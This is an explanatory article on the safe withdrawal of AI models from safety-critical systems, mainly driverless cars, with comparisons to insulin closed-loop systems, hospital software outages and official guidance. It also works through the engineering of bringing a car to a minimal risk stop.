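# Withdrawing an AI model from self-driving cars and other safety-critical systems

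## What it means to withdraw the model that drives a car

People's physical safety depends on some AI models, and withdrawing such a model can injure someone, just as its failure can. Withdrawal is a deliberate decision to stop using a model, partly or entirely, temporarily or permanently. Withdrawing a photo filter causes some inconvenience and costs some money. Withdrawing the model that drives a car is harder, because the car may be moving when the order is given, and because people who relied on the car will have to travel some other way.

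In May 2026, a driverless taxi carrying Elliot Slade and his fiancée from San Mateo to San Francisco sped through a freeway construction zone with police chasing it. Slade thought they were going to die. The car eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood. Its operator, Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that leads the industry, later recalled nearly 3,900 cars over such incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

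If an engineer at Waymo had been watching that ride and had correctly concluded that the model should not be driving, shutting it off immediately would have left two people traveling at freeway speed with nothing steering the car. Neither passenger was driving, and Waymo's remote staff do not steer. Only software already on board could have stopped the car, and much of that software was the model the engineer distrusted.

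### What the model does and where it runs

The standard vocabulary for driving automation comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International. It defines the driving task as steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings, responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres and signalling to other people on the road, but not choosing the destination. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that can do the whole task on a sustained basis, with no human watching the road.

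Of that work, the model handles perception, prediction and planning. According to Waymo, one component combines camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) readings over time to produce labelled objects. Another, trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets rare and complicated scenes. A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories, the paths the car might follow. The remaining task is control, which means turning the chosen path into movements of the steering, brakes and throttle.

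Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) explains that the company trains large "teacher" models, then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce what the teachers do. The students run on the vehicle's own computer, where a separate layer checks every trajectory the model proposes. Waymo (2026) describes this layer as AI-based too, and defends it against rival designs in which a single network turns raw camera pixels into steering commands and engineers struggle to see how it reached a decision. Waymo has a commercial interest in that comparison. The design matters for withdrawal because it gives somebody who distrusts the model another onboard system to rely on. It is less clear how far they could rely on it, since a program that can reject a bad path may not be able to drive the car well by itself. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, described the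 underlying difficulty in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), saying that physical AI has no refresh button.

Each car holds its own copy of the model that drives it, so a car that loses its connection still has the model. The network carries other things, such as ride assignments, requests for advice, software updates and orders to keep out of an area. Nobody can withdraw the model by switching off a server, as a company could with a chatbot, because the order has to reach every car.

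### Who takes over

The consequences of switching off a driving model depend on who or what drives next, which is generally called the fallback. SAE International uses the term more narrowly, for the response after a failure or when the car is about to leave the conditions its designers built it for. In that response, a person resumes driving or stops the car, or the automated driving system stops it. In the wider sense, the fallback might also be a simpler program or an older model.

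SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and the levels differ mostly in where they place this duty.

| Kind of automation | Who watches the road | Who takes over | When the system lets go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance (Levels 1 and 2) | The driver, throughout | The driver, at once | Immediately, when the driver asks |
| Conditional automation (Level 3) | The system, while a person stays ready | That person, after an alert | Some seconds after the alert, or immediately if the person asks |
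| Driverless operation (Level 4) | The system | The system | After a safe stop, or once a human is driving |

Level 5 would work like Level 4, but on any road a human could drive. The levels describe the roles that the driver and the system are designed to have, so a Level 2 driver who has stopped paying attention still counts as the fallback.

Withdrawal is awkward for the systems in the bottom row. Driver assistance is easy to turn off, at least on paper, because a driver is already supervising. A driverless car should not release control merely because somebody wants it to, and the SAE definitions allow the system to delay even when a passenger asks. This is sensible engineering, but it means that the normal way of switching the system off requires it to keep working for a little longer.

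In that time, the car has to reach a minimal risk condition, a "stable, stopped condition" that lowers the chance of a crash when the trip cannot or should not go on. A car on a freeway might leave the active lanes and park on the shoulder, but depending on what has failed and where, stopping in its current path also meets the definition. If the failure is so bad that the automated driving system can no longer control the car, a separate vehicle function may bring it to a controlled stop in its path. SAE International calls this a failure mitigation strategy and does not count it as part of the automated driving system.

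A driving system's operating domain is the roads, areas, speeds and weather that its designers built it to drive in. One SAE example is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour. A company can partly withdraw its model by shrinking this domain, for example by taking the model off freeways but leaving it running in town.

In remote assistance, staff at a distance respond to a driverless car's requests for help without steering it. If a car stops for a large object in its lane, for instance, a person looking through its cameras might see that the object is an empty bag and tell the car to go ahead. The automated driving system still does the driving. In remote driving, by contrast, a person brakes and steers from elsewhere. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the rules the department adopted in 2026, distinguishes the two and also allows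 a remote assistant to alert the system that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition.

About 70 of these staff were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026). Waymo said that only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The staffing ratio is workable if cars seldom need help, but outsiders cannot check whether that is the case. Senator Ed Markey questioned seven companies, and none disclosed how often its assistants intervene, Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports.

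### Four events that look alike

A driverless car stopped with its hazard lights on looks much the same to a passerby whatever the reason. Four quite different events can make a car stop this way, and arguments about "shutting down" self-driving cars tend to confuse them.

A fault is a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably, and it happens without anyone deciding on it. If a computing module dies, for example, the car switches to a spare and uses it to reach a minimal risk condition. Engineers design the fallback for this kind of event, and it depends on the car detecting that something is wrong. The construction-zone incidents are more troubling because the car might not detect the problem. According to the recall notice, the software could fail to recognise the zone or could put avoiding other freeway hazards first. This can happen with every component working, so there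 may be nothing on board to trigger a fallback, in which case someone outside the car has to notice.

A commanded stop is an instruction to one car or many to end the trip now. It may come from a passenger or remote staff. The model stays on and carries out the instruction.

A temporary suspension takes the model out of some or all service until a condition is met. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 after more of the company's cars entered construction zones, and that Waymo then halted freeway driving across the United States. The state cited an "imminent hazard", which its rules define as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue until an investigation can finish. Waymo had already restricted freeway trips once, while it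 investigated that spring's incidents.

A permanent withdrawal means the model never drives again. If a better model is ready to go into the same cars, passengers may experience the change as an upgrade. If none is ready, the service ends too.

The word "recall" adds to the confusion because it suggests cars going back to a garage. Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November 2026. One concerned how its cars respond to police directing traffic by hand. It involved no withdrawal, and Waymo had finished sending out the corrected software on 6 November. The other concerned closed freeway lanes and had no finished remedy, so Waymo withdrew its cars from freeways in the meantime.

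### Harm from stopping and harm from absence

In writing on AI governance, the idea that removing a model might itself be dangerous can be traced fairly precisely to *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023). The paper sets out what a developer could do on discovering that a model already in use is dangerous, from banning individual users to shutting the model down completely. One measure is to prohibit "high-stakes applications", which a footnote defines as "applications where the failure or removal of the model could result in significant harm", with self-driving cars as the example.

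The footnote defines a safety-critical deployment as any use of AI in which the failure or removal of the model could cause significant harm. Safety engineers have always worried about failure. Including removal means that a responsible company's deliberate decision to withdraw a model, even for good reasons, can fall in the same category as a breakdown. O'Brien and colleagues warn elsewhere in the paper that shutdown may cause deaths in certain industries, and that the problem will worsen as more people adopt models and put them to more sensitive uses. The car is a slightly odd example for them, since they were writing about models that customers reach over the internet and that the developer can cut off centrally. A model copied into thousands of vehicles is harder to cut off. But the definition does not depend on how the model is delivered, so it applies to cars too.

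The footnote doesn't specify when the harm from removal occurs, and the right response depends on the timing. Some of it is the harm of stopping, which is caused by the act of switching the model off. A badly executed withdrawal could look like what happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic signals and mobile networks and many of Waymo's roughly 1,000 cars in the city stopped, some of them in intersections. Mayor Daniel Lurie heard that they were blocking emergency vehicles and phoned the company's chief executive to get them off the road. Waymo suspended service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon, and tow trucks spent hours clearing cars, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars first stopped without anyone deciding to withdraw them. Outside experts suspected that they had lost contact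 with remote assistance, but Waymo did not explain why they stayed put so long.

The harm from the model's absence builds up while it is out of use, because its replacement performs worse. For a taxi service, the replacement is mostly human drivers. Waymo reports that its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over the same distance. If that is even roughly right, a long suspension causes extra injuries that no one will ever trace to it. The replacement may also be unavailable when people need it. During the San Francisco blackout, the city's rail services had to cut back too.

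These harms occur on different timescales. The harm of stopping occurs within seconds or hours and depends on where the cars are at the time. A company can avoid most of it by letting each car finish its trip and then assigning it no new ones. The harm of absence is almost zero on the first evening and grows with every mile that somebody else drives instead. Withdrawing the model hastily makes the harm of stopping worse and has little effect on the harm of absence. But a defective model keeps driving until it is withdrawn, so anyone deciding on a withdrawal has to weigh both harms against the danger of leaving it in use.

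Waymo's November 2026 recall filings cover 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. An order to stop everything would have to reach all of them, about 50% more than in February. In California alone, the company completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to state data in Hubbard's (2026) *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Its cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, so a sudden stop would often endanger only people outside the car.

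## How to tell whether removing a model would cause serious harm

O'Brien and colleagues' definition of a safety-critical deployment doesn't include a way to estimate the harm from removing a model. Self-driving cars are an easy case, but a hospital or an electricity company might run dozens of models, and the ones whose loss would hurt people are not always the ones that sound important. A program that looks for tumours on scans may be very valuable but easy to switch off for a week if radiologists are looking at the same scans anyway.

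Five questions do most of the sorting:

1. Does the model act, or only advise?
2. How soon does harm follow if it stops?
3. What takes over, and how much worse is it?
4. How many units stop together?
5. How long would a replacement take?

This is an informal test, and one alarming answer rarely settles the matter. The harm of stopping depends mostly on whether the fallback can take over before anyone gets hurt. The harm of absence behaves more like a multiplication:

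harm of absence ≈ units out of use × extra harm per unit per day × days until a replacement works

If any of the three numbers is close to zero, the total probably is too, so a model can be very useful and still be safe to remove.

### Why the answers matter

Removing a model that only advises leaves the person who makes the decisions less well informed, but removing one that acts can leave nobody in charge. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, distinguishes four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the system takes no further step until a person confirms it. At the second, the system does part of the work, but people can intervene at any time and share in most decisions. At the third, people mainly supervise and step in when something unexpected happens. At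 the highest, they decide only whether to use the system and perhaps where to send it.

Removing an autonomous system is dangerous only if stopping its work would cause harm. The catalogue lists a robot vacuum cleaner as an example of its top level of autonomy, where a robotaxi also belongs, but anyone can unplug a vacuum cleaner without causing harm.

The official level of autonomy can also be wrong. Poretschkin and colleagues warn that people who trust a system too much stop supervising it properly, so it ends up with more autonomy than its designers intended. If staff accept a model's recommendation every time, the model is in practice making the decision. An assessor should find out how often staff overrule it.

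Whether removing a model would cause serious harm depends partly on whether the fallback can take over before the harm occurs. A car on a freeway needs constant steering, so a person who needs ten seconds to understand the scene cannot take over in time. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies, describes a much slower case, in which a fictional model would warn of generator failures 30 days ahead. The maintenance team would hardly notice if that model went down for an afternoon, but if it were gone for several months and nobody resumed scheduled inspections, the generator might break down without warning.

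Finding out how well a fallback works today is much harder than naming one. Staff who did a job by hand five years ago may be out of practice, or there may be fewer of them. Poretschkin and colleagues want assessors to establish whether users would have to take over at short notice, and whether they could still do so in the long term. If a company is considering withdrawal because a model has become unreliable, it should compare the fallback with the model's current performance, not last year's.

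One broken unit is usually a small problem because others can cover for it. A passenger whose taxi breaks down can call another. In a common-cause failure, many units fail together because they share software, a network or support staff, and there may be nothing left nearby to help. Withdrawing a model is similar because it normally affects every copy. Coping well with single breakdowns is therefore little evidence that an organisation could cope with a withdrawal.

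People have to rely on the fallback until a replacement is working at every site, which can be much later than the day an engineer finishes the fix. An earlier version of the model is often the quickest replacement to install, but it may contain the same fault. O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer who cannot tell whether it does may have to withdraw the earlier versions as well.

### Seven uses compared

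Only the insulin verdict below is based on a trial in which researchers took the system away from people. The others are judgments about typical arrangements, and the verdict could be different for a particular hospital or control room.

| Use | Acts or advises | Harm could follow within | What takes over | What stops together | Likely time to replace | Safe to remove? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
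| Robotaxi | Acts | Seconds, if moving | Onboard software to stop the car, then human drivers | The whole fleet | Weeks or longer | Only once each car has stopped safely, and a long absence has a cost |
| Driver assistance | Acts under supervision | Seconds, if in use | The driver | Every car with that software | Weeks or longer | Usually, especially between trips |
| Automated insulin delivery | Acts | Hours | A simpler program, or the user | Every pump with that software | Weeks to months | Yes, with notice and a good fallback |
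| Hospital deterioration alerts | Advises | Hours | Routine checks by staff | One hospital or a group | Days to months | Usually, if routine checks have continued |
| Power grid control | Either | Seconds if it acts, hours if it advises | Conventional automation and operators | Possibly a region | Months | Only if the conventional controls work without it |
| Emergency call handling | Either | Minutes | Human call-takers | All calls in an area | Days to months | Not unless staff can absorb the full load |
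| Office chatbot | Mostly advises | Rarely at all | Staff doing the work themselves | A company | Hours to days | Yes |

Removing a model that answers emergency calls or sorts them by urgency could cause serious harm, even though the model is less impressive than one that drives a car. Callers may have only minutes, and the staff who take over may handle each call very well but be too few for the number of calls. Suppose the model deals with 30% of calls unaided and the centre has cut its staff to match. If the model is removed, the people who were handling the other 70% face about 43% more calls each. They could probably manage on a quiet night, but a major accident would overwhelm them. If the centre has kept enough staff to handle all the calls, the same model is fairly safe to remove.

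Hospital deterioration alerts are programs that look for signs in a patient's pulse, blood pressure or test results that the patient is getting worse. Switching one off is less dangerous than it sounds, because the program only gives advice and nurses normally measure the same things on their rounds. It becomes more dangerous if the hospital has cut back those rounds because the alerts seemed to make them unnecessary, or if clinicians have lost some of their skill at spotting trouble without help.

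Driver assistance controls the car and acts quickly, but it is fairly safe to remove because a driver is supervising it. A manufacturer can make removal even safer by preventing the feature from starting on the next trip instead of switching it off during a drive, when the driver might have to take over halfway round a bend.

Removing an office chatbot is unlikely to cause serious harm. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been around long enough for much else to depend on it. A general-purpose model is harder to judge, because the model under an office chatbot may also be running inside an emergency service. In one scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a developer limits how often customers can use a dangerous model but exempts customers it approved in advance in fields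 such as emergency services and energy. This works only if someone has already asked the five questions about each customer.

### Taking insulin control away from people who relied on it

Automated insulin delivery is the clearest example of a valuable system that people can lose without immediate disaster. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, so they have to take it. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar (hypoglycaemia), which can lead to unconsciousness and death. Too little lets blood sugar rise, which damages the body over years. In the shorter term, too little insulin can also cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

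A closed-loop system connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump, and an algorithm adjusts the dose as the readings change. In Control-IQ, made by Tandem Diabetes Care, the algorithm forecasts glucose levels and corrects the dose to keep them within a target range, but the user still has to announce meals. This software is much more limited than the model that drives a taxi, so evidence from it concerns the removal of automatic control in general.

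*Glycemic Outcomes of Use of CLC Versus PLGS in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Beck and Raghinaru, 2020) studied 109 people aged 14 to 72 who had already used Control-IQ for six months at seven US diabetes centres. The researchers randomly chose 54 to keep it and moved the other 55 to a simpler program for 13 weeks. The simpler program used the same pump and sensor, so the control software was the only part of the equipment that differed.

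That program was a predictive low-glucose suspend system. *Utility and precision evidence of technology*, a review of diabetes devices, explains that such a system follows the trend in a person's glucose and shuts off insulin when a low is imminent. It restarts the insulin when glucose recovers. It protects only against lows, since it cannot give extra insulin to bring down a high reading.

The main measure was the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. Among the people who switched, it fell from 70.0% to 60.4%, a loss of about 2.3 hours a day. It had been 61.8% before they first used the closed loop. It also fell among the people who kept Control-IQ, from 71.1% to 67.6%. After adjusting for starting levels and other differences, Brown and colleagues estimated the difference between the groups at 5.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.6 to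 8.3).

Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis, and the groups spent about the same amount of time with very low glucose. But the people who switched spent more time with very high glucose. Their average share of time above 250 mg/dL rose from 8.2% to 12.8%. Three of them had episodes of high blood sugar with ketones, an early warning of ketoacidosis, while nobody who kept the algorithm did. The researchers traced two of these episodes to faulty infusion sets, the tubing that delivers the insulin, and one to a kidney stone. With so few events, it is hard to tell whether the closed loop would have prevented any.

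So the benefit was real, and people lost most or all of it when the algorithm was removed, but they only returned to roughly where they had started. The simpler program protected them from the harm that can kill overnight, but not from the kind that builds up over years. The harm of stopping was therefore close to zero, while the harm of absence was substantial but slow. Thirteen weeks is too short to observe the complications that poor control eventually causes, so these results only show that the algorithm is safe to remove for a while.

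The withdrawal in the trial was also carefully managed. The participants were experienced and attended university clinics. Staff phoned the people who switched after one week and again after two, reviewed their device data and changed their treatment where necessary. If a regulator disabled every such pump at once, most users would get no call. Anyone who had to go back to injections without a sensor would also have a much poorer fallback than the one in the trial.

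A less orderly withdrawal interrupted the trial. Tandem suspended Control-IQ in clinical trials after finding that, under certain conditions, the software mishandled readings from the glucose sensor, which could distort its forecasts and the insulin it delivered. The trade publication MedTech Dive reported at the time that the fault had caused no known injuries and that Tandem expected to send out a fix remotely by the end of the month.

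In the American trial, the suspension lasted about four weeks and affected 50 of the 54 people who were meant to keep the algorithm, which explains some of their decline. The gap between the groups widened to 7.5 points when Brown and colleagues left those weeks out.

French children waited longer, in a trial where the suspension lasted 100 days, from 8 March to 16 June 2019. Coutant, Bismuth and colleagues (2023) followed 60 children aged 6 to 12 from this trial in *Hybrid Closed Loop Overcomes the Impact of Missed or Suboptimal Meal Boluses*. Fifty of them had already joined and spent ten weeks using a pump and sensor without the closed loop. Towards the end of that period, their glucose was in range 54% of the time. Later, when the algorithm was running day and night, the figure for the whole group was 67%, or about three more hours a day.

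This comparison is weaker than the American one because the suspension was not randomized, and every child went through the phases in the same order while growing older. But it captures ordinary behaviour better than a short test would. Coutant and colleagues chose not to use the two weeks before the trial's main phase as their baseline, because the children had been unusually careful then and missed almost no doses.

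They also found that the share of days on which a child missed at least one mealtime dose rose from 12% during the suspension to 22% after 72 weeks with the algorithm. On days with two or more missed doses, children without the closed loop were in range only 45% of the time. The algorithm helped most on these days, raising that figure by about 17 points. If families had come to rely on the algorithm to make up for missed doses, a second withdrawal might have hurt more than the first, at least until they got back into the habit of giving them. A hospital that measured the gap between the algorithm and its fallback only at installation would miss this change.

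Insulin users have one advantage over passengers in a driverless car because their fallback takes over regularly, which makes it much easier to trust than one that exists only in a manual. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* reports a trial of a rival device in which participants spent more than 94% of their time in automatic mode but left it about 1.2 times a week each. Sometimes they turned it off themselves, and sometimes a sensor had expired. About a quarter of these exits happened overnight. None of the participants developed ketoacidosis.

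### When hospitals lost their software together

The insulin trial involved a few dozen people switching under supervision. Far more people lost their software without warning on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers and servers. The outage didn't involve AI, but it is evidence about what happens when many units stop together and how long they take to come back.

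Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, used scans they were already running to look for signs of ransomware on hospital networks. Every few hours, their programs contacted internet addresses belonging to US hospitals that used records software from the company Epic, and recorded which addresses did not respond. They compared the day of the outage with the two weeks on either side.

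Of 2,232 hospitals with usable data, 759 (34%) had disruptions that the scans could detect. One set of scans covered the connections hospitals use to share patient records. Tully and colleagues recorded an average of six failures a day among these connections before the outage, and 128 on 19 July. Hospitals deal with scattered failures all the time, but a plan that copes with six a day across the country might rely on the unstated assumption that a neighbouring hospital or a shared laboratory is still working.

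The number of failures is a poor measure of danger, though. Four of the researchers checked by hand what each of 1,098 disrupted services did. They classed 239 of them, or 22%, as directly involved in patient care, including access to scans and health records and some systems for monitoring fetuses. Another 15%, such as staff rotas, helped to run the hospital, and 5% supported research. The remaining 57% either had no evident bearing on patients, as with some donation pages, or could not be identified. Anyone estimating the harm of withdrawing a model would have to sort the affected services in a similar way, preferably before the withdrawal.

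Most of the hospitals whose recovery times the researchers reported recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than 48. CrowdStrike had distributed the faulty update over the internet, but crashed computers couldn't download the fix. Recovery was slow partly because a technician had to go to each one. Someone planning to withdraw a model should check whether its replacement can be installed on a system that has already stopped working. A car that has lost its driving software may also be unable to download the next version by itself.

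The researchers observed networks from outside and did not measure deaths, delays or errors, so the study doesn't show that patients came to harm. An address that stopped responding might belong to a hospital whose staff had found a way around the problem. A planned withdrawal could also be less chaotic, because the person ordering it can choose a quiet hour, warn people and start with one site. An emergency withdrawal may allow none of that, in which case it is reasonable to expect disorder like that of 19 July 2024.

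A fallback may work at first but not for as long as it is needed. Hospitals whose systems go down can switch to paper, and many could presumably manage that way for an afternoon. But hospitals that resort to such procedures after a successful cyberattack need them for more than 24 days on average, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on the CrowdStrike incident. Over that time, paper records pile up, people get tired, and postponed operations become urgent. The "extra harm per day" in the multiplication above is therefore unlikely to stay constant, so an assessor should ask about the fourth week as well as the first hour.

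### What official guidance asks for

Agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote CISA's guidance in December 2025. It is for organisations that run operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment in places such as dams, factories and power stations. The guidance is voluntary but unusually direct about removing AI.

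CISA and its partners want every process that uses AI to have a failsafe that returns it to traditional automation or manual control. Operators should set thresholds in advance for triggering that return, such as the model's output falling below a safety standard. Their emergency procedures should include ways to bypass or replace the model. They should also keep an inventory of AI components and of anything else that relies on them. These dependencies are easy to overlook. For example, switching off a forecast that looks harmless could also cut off data that another system's controller needs.

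The agencies would limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved, because trouble can escalate before operators notice it. They also advise that large language models, the kind behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. If an electricity company followed all this advice, its grid model would be fairly safe to remove. The verdict in the table depends on the conventional controls still working, and the agencies are in effect asking operators to keep them working. The guidance leaves each operator to make the difficult decisions about how good the manual fallback must be and how long it must last.

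In Fraunhofer's catalogue, Poretschkin and colleagues ask organisations to identify the situations in which they would have to shut down a live AI application, partly or completely. These include injury, property damage and violations of personal rights, such as discrimination that nobody can fix immediately. For each situation, the organisation should write down how shutting down would affect people, its work and its costs, then compare these effects with the damage that could follow if the application kept running.

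The resulting plan covers short, medium-term and permanent shutdowns, as well as the removal of single functions. It records why the system or function is being stopped, how urgent this is, who will do it and how, what will compensate for the loss, and whom the loss will affect. An organisation also has to check other systems and business processes that use the function, and prepare ways to reduce the effect on them.

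One weakness of the catalogue is its rule for who has to do this work. The requirement is in a chapter on human autonomy, which rates an application mainly by how far it restricts people's ability to understand a situation and act. Applications with a low rating can skip that chapter's detailed analysis. One example of a low rating is personalised route planning, which is reasonable for a tourist but less so for an ambulance crew. A separate chapter on functional safety also deals with shutdowns and might cover the ambulance crew's system. Still, the five questions would be a better filter, because they start from what happens when the system is gone.

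The catalogue's central comparison is sound, but the 2019 insulin suspension shows how hard it can be to make. Continuing meant accepting a rare fault that had injured nobody but could in theory have caused hypoglycaemia, perhaps while the user was asleep. If use stopped, users would almost certainly spend two or three fewer hours a day in the healthy blood sugar range. For four weeks, stopping looks like the right choice, because a month of somewhat higher blood sugar does little lasting damage, while a single severe low can kill.

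The answer is less obvious for the French children. They spent about 5% of their time with low blood sugar without the algorithm, and 3% once they had it back. The suspension was meant to protect them from lows but seems to have left them with more. Most of these were presumably mild, and the fault might have caused a severe one, so these figures aren't enough to judge whether Tandem should have acted differently. But the case for suspending the algorithm was strongest on the first day, when everyone expected a fix by the end of the month, and someone should have weighed the risks again as the weeks went by.

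## How to bring one driverless car to a safe stop

When researchers in the American insulin trial withdrew the closed-loop system, a simpler program took over on the same pump, and the switch was not urgent. A moving car also needs a fallback, but the fallback must take over within a fraction of a second. It must then bring the car to a stable stop, called a minimal risk condition, among drivers who don't know anything is wrong.

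Cutting the power to a driverless car does not bring it to a safe stop. A factory press stops soon after someone hits the red button, so its engineers can treat "off" as the safe state. A car at 130 km/h covers 36 metres a second and could roll for well over a kilometre without braking. It would leave its lane long before that. A car 1.9 metres wide in a 3.7-metre lane has 0.9 metres to spare on each side. If it points one degree off the direction of the road, it uses up that margin in about 1.4 seconds. Without power, it may also lose its hazard lights and the link staff use to talk to passengers.

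A car still has to be driven while it comes to a stop, and the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out in unusual detail one way to do this. It governs automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists, with a person in the driver's seat who stays ready to take over. A robotaxi has nobody in that seat, but the physics and most of the decisions are the same.

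### Noticing the fault and handing over

Some faults are easy to notice, such as when a computer stops sending the regular signal that shows it is running, a camera picture goes black, or a planned path arrives late. The UN regulation requires the system to check itself continuously, including the range of its sensors. A frozen picture is more dangerous than a black one because it still looks like a road. The hardest faults to catch are misjudgments like those in Waymo's construction-zone incidents.

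Once the car detects a fault, it has to determine whether the main model can still drive. The model may be the best driver available for the next half minute if one radar unit has failed, but it is risky to let it keep driving if the model's computer is producing nonsense. The UN regulation separates the two cases. After an ordinary failure, the system asks the person to take over and keeps driving in the meantime, but it may begin to stop at once if the failure is severe, such as the loss of an essential control unit or of the brakes. The manufacturer has to declare in advance which failures count as severe.

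An engineer withdrawing a model over a known defect faces much the same choice. A model that misreads closed freeway lanes is probably still good enough to park on a quiet street, and letting it do so is safer than switching it off mid-journey. The engineer can't assume the same of a model that an intruder has tampered with.

In a car with a driver, the handover starts with a warning. The system turns off any film or game on the car's own screens, and the warning must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car brings itself to a standstill, which the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre. Except in a severe failure, it must wait at least ten seconds after the first warning before starting the manoeuvre. It should then aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop.

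At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, those figures give:

distance during the handover = 36.1 × 10 = 361 m

braking time = 36.1 ÷ 4 = 9 s

braking distance = 36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) = 163 m

A car whose driver never responds therefore travels about 524 metres in 19 seconds, unless the system slows it down during the warning, which it may do. A robotaxi has no driver to wait for. If its fallback takes over in half a second, the car travels 18 metres during the handover and 181 metres in total. But the fallback must already be running, because a program that took three seconds to start would add 108 metres with nothing steering the car.

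A safe stop also depends on how far ahead the car can see. At 130 km/h, the regulation requires sensors that reach at least 150 metres ahead, based on braking at 5 m/s². Gentle braking takes 163 metres, so a car with the minimum equipment starts braking before it can see where it will stop. This is acceptable if the forward sensors still work, because the car sees further as it advances and can brake harder if something appears. If those sensors have failed, the car has no sensor data for the last stretch of road. On packed snow, where a car might manage only 2 m/s², the braking distance doubles to 326 metres. The regulation therefore requires the system to lower its maximum speed in poor conditions, before anything has gone wrong.

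### Choosing where to stop

Stopping in the lane is the easiest option for the car but the hardest for the drivers behind it, while driving to a parking place is hardest for the car and easiest for those drivers. The table assumes that the car is travelling at 130 km/h in the middle lane of three and that the fallback already has control.

| Where it stops | What the car must sense | What must still work | Time and distance | Remaining danger |
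|---|---|---|---|---|
| In its lane | The lane and anything ahead | Brakes, steering and a basic controller | 9 s, 163 m | A following driver hits it |
| On the shoulder | Also traffic beside and behind, and whether the shoulder is free | A controller that can change lanes | About 23 s, 474 m | Traffic passes very close, or the shoulder is narrow or blocked |
| In a parking place | Everything that normal driving requires | Nearly the whole automated driving system | Minutes, often several kilometres | The fault gets worse on the way |

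The shoulder figures are for a car that slows to 80 km/h at 4 m/s², makes two seven-second lane changes and then brakes to a standstill. In each lane change, the car signals for three seconds and moves across in four, about as fast as the regulation's limit on sideways acceleration permits. Stopping on the shoulder therefore requires more than twice as much driving from a system that has just had a failure.

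It also requires a good view backwards. During a stopping manoeuvre, the car should not make an approaching driver brake harder than 3.7 m/s². If it sees nobody behind, it must assume that another car is just out of range and going 30 km/h over the limit, up to 160 km/h. Suppose that driver starts braking 0.4 seconds after the lane change begins and must stay at least one second behind. The view the car needs to the rear is then:

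closing speed × 0.4 + closing speed² ÷ (2 × 3.7) + own speed × 1

For a car still doing 130 km/h where that is the limit, this comes to about 49 metres. For one that has slowed to 80 km/h, it is about 98 metres. Slowing down before moving over feels cautious, but it doubles the distance the rear sensors have to cover. (The regulation assumes slower traffic for the final move onto a hard shoulder.)

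Under the regulation, the system must choose the stopping place that reduces risk most in the circumstances. The regulation allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the manoeuvre. A car that has lost its side or rear sensors may still have to stop where it is.

Stopping in the lane is often reasonable in a city, because a car travelling at 40 km/h can stop in about 15 metres and three seconds, and the traffic behind it is slow. Exceptions include level crossings, tunnels and the road outside a fire station. Even a fallback that can interpret little of a scene could store a map of places where it should stop only if it has no alternative.

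California's 2026 rules contain fewer numerical requirements. A company applying to deploy driverless cars must describe how a car comes to a controlled stop after a dangerous failure, including how it moves a safe distance from the active lanes "to the extent practicable". It must also describe the systems that keep the car going until it reaches a suitable place to stop, according to the California DMV. The qualification is unavoidable because some roads have no shoulder, but it leaves the company to explain what its cars can do with each sensor missing.

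### Warning others and getting people out

Under the UN regulation, the hazard lights come on when the stopping manoeuvre begins, and the indicators replace them during a lane change. Once the car is stationary, the hazard lights stay on and the automated system switches off. The car may not move again without manual input, and nobody can reactivate the system until the engine is next started. This prevents a faulty system from driving away on its own. A robotaxi cannot follow this rule literally, because it may have no one inside who can drive.

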